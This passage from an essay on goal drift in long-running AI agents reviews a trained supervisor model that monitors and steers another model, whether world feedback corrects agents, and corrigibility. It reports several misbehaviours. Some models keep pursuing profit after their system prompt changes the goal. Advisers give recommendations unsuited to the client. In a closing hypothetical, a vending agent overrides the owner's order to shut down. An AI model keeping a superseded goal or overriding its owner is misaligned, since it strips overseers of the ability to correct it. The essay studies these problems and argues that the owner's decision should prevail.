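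The evidence is also thin. The main comparison covers one game, with three runs per version, and the score for abandonment was defined in only two of the three runs without the store. No version completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so an agent can follow its plan and still fail to complete a level. The distinction is still useful because the two failures need different repairs. For example, reminding a king of his goal would not correct his mistaken belief that the handmaiden is the princess.

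### A supervisor that steps in

Shen and colleagues tested a check that runs during the task. A second language model, the steering agent, monitors the model doing the task and can intervene. At each step, the steering agent makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether an intervention would matter. It reasons at length and writes guidance for the first model only if the probability of "yes" is high enough.

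The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. From the same point in a task, they let the first model continue alone and also tried several interventions. The importance of a point *s* is the average size of the change that the interventions made:

*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|

*G* is the number of interventions, *R*ⱼ is the average reward after intervention *j*, and *b* is the average reward without any intervention. If the first model's average reward is 0.4 on its own, and two interventions lead to average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, the importance is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Harmful interventions also raise the importance, because a point where an intervention lowers the reward still matters to the outcome. A separate part of the training rewards only interventions that help.

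On seven sets of questions that required searching for information, the first model scored 42.7 out of 100 by itself. The researchers also had the same supervisor plan the search beforehand or check the answer afterwards, with these changes in the score:

| When the supervisor helps | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search (planning) | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| After the search (verification) | −1.1 | +2.2 |
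| During the search (steering) | +1.8 | +6.7 |

The trained steering agent intervened only 0.93 times per task on average. When the researchers let it intervene as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.1 points.

In a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened every time one agent passed work to another lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the same arrangement raised the score by 5.3 points. A check therefore has to be good at recognising drift. A planner's test for threats is good at this by design, but a language model's judgement may not be.

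These results favour checking each step over planning everything at the start, but they are weak evidence about long tasks because a search took only about six turns. The scores also measure correct answers, not drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the one it supervised, so it may have helped partly by supplying better ideas about where to search. Planning and verification used the same supervisor, so the comparison between the three is fair.

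### Does the world correct agents?

Agents can get feedback on their mistakes that a story does not provide. If a novelist forgets that the king is dead, nothing prevents the novelist from having him speak in the next chapter. An agent that forgets to restock a vending machine sees its sales stop, and one that breaks a program sees an error message. In the simple recovery model used to explain compounding error, this feedback would raise the chance of getting back on course, so agents might need a planner's records less than story generators do.

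Feedback helps when an agent interprets it correctly. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. More often, the models received an accurate signal that the goods had not arrived but drew the wrong conclusion. Feedback can also be false. In *Sell Me This Stock*, a test that gave AI financial advisers manipulated data, eight models made recommendations unsuited to the client's risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns.

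The objection also assumes that feedback from the world shows whether an agent is meeting its goal. A falling bank balance does if the goal is to make money. But rising profits don't show that a fund has reduced its emissions, and in the trading test, agents that had drifted received favourable news about their new strategy. Feedback may correct an agent's beliefs about how to reach a goal and still reinforce its pursuit of a different one.

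### Nobody can list every action

A planner's guarantee depends on correct descriptions of every action, and no one can write these for a company's email or the whole internet. The delivery problem shows how easily a description can be wrong. If the vending agent had used a planner with the rule that goods are in storage on their expected delivery date, the planner would have allowed the same early attempt to restock the machine and recorded every condition as met.

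So the guarantee does not carry over to agents, but they can still check individual facts and protect individual rules. For example, before restocking, an agent can look in the storage room instead of relying on a rule about deliveries. This check needs only one fact about one action. Similarly, constraint pinning protects a single rule without a model of everything else. Partial records can reduce drift in the parts of a task that they cover, but an agent may complete its checklist and wrongly conclude that the whole task is done.

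### Agents that finish long tasks

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the best vending agents remain steady for a simulated year. Drift is therefore not an unavoidable result of writing one token after another, nor a general barrier to long tasks.

But agents rarely do such work from a transcript alone. A software project has files that keep their state, a written description of the problem and tests that fail when something breaks, and these partly replace a planner's record. In their survey of agents with long tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks when that software is better. Agents' success at programming is therefore compatible with the argument from stories, but it would confirm that argument only if the agents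 got worse without these records.

An agent can also finish a task while breaking an instruction. In Chen's example, the assistant completes its job by sending the contract, which breaks the company's rule. Success in software does not extend to all work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. They may have fallen short for reasons other than drift.

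### When an agent should let go

The last objection is that an agent could hold on to its goal too firmly. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people responsible for them. In the emergency room example, if the hospital's managers realise that their rule is harming patients, they need an agent that will drop it.

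In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman explains how people can commit to a plan and still change their minds. In his account, someone who intends to do something has settled the question for now, so they look for ways to do it and ignore options that conflict with it. People need this stability because they have limited time to think and others rely on their plans. But intentions can be revised. A reasonable person has good habits about when to reconsider, so they respond to important new facts without routinely reopening every question.

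Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this account into a design for artificial agents in 1988. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets some of them through for consideration if they meet certain conditions. An agent would never get anything done if its override were too sensitive, and would continue with a pointless plan if it weren't sensitive enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reconsidered too easily when it closed its vending business. It had tried to restock the machine too early and failed, which was a poor reason to reconsider the whole business.

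One of Menon and colleagues' tests is relevant to the second kind. They gave an agent the profit goal for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons first usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched.

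Here, keeping a goal was compatible with accepting a new one. GPT-5.1 was the best at resisting drift and also changed its goal when the system prompt changed, while Qwen3-235B was poor at both. Both required following the current instructions instead of the pattern in the transcript, so a clear record of the current goal could help with both. However, the researchers replaced the old instructions without announcing the change, so the test measured whether agents noticed a new goal, not whether they would resist it after noticing.

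Bratman's account does not fully answer the objection, because it concerns people who reconsider their own plans for their own reasons. Suppose the owner tells the vending agent in October to close the business. An agent that reconsiders its plans sensibly might consider the order, calculate that closing would reduce the final balance, and keep the business open. It would have reconsidered properly by the standard of its goal, but the decision belonged to the owner. An agent's record therefore has to include who may change the goal, and a change from that person has to take effect even if it conflicts with the old goal. A story planner meets this requirement automatically, because only the author can set its goal.
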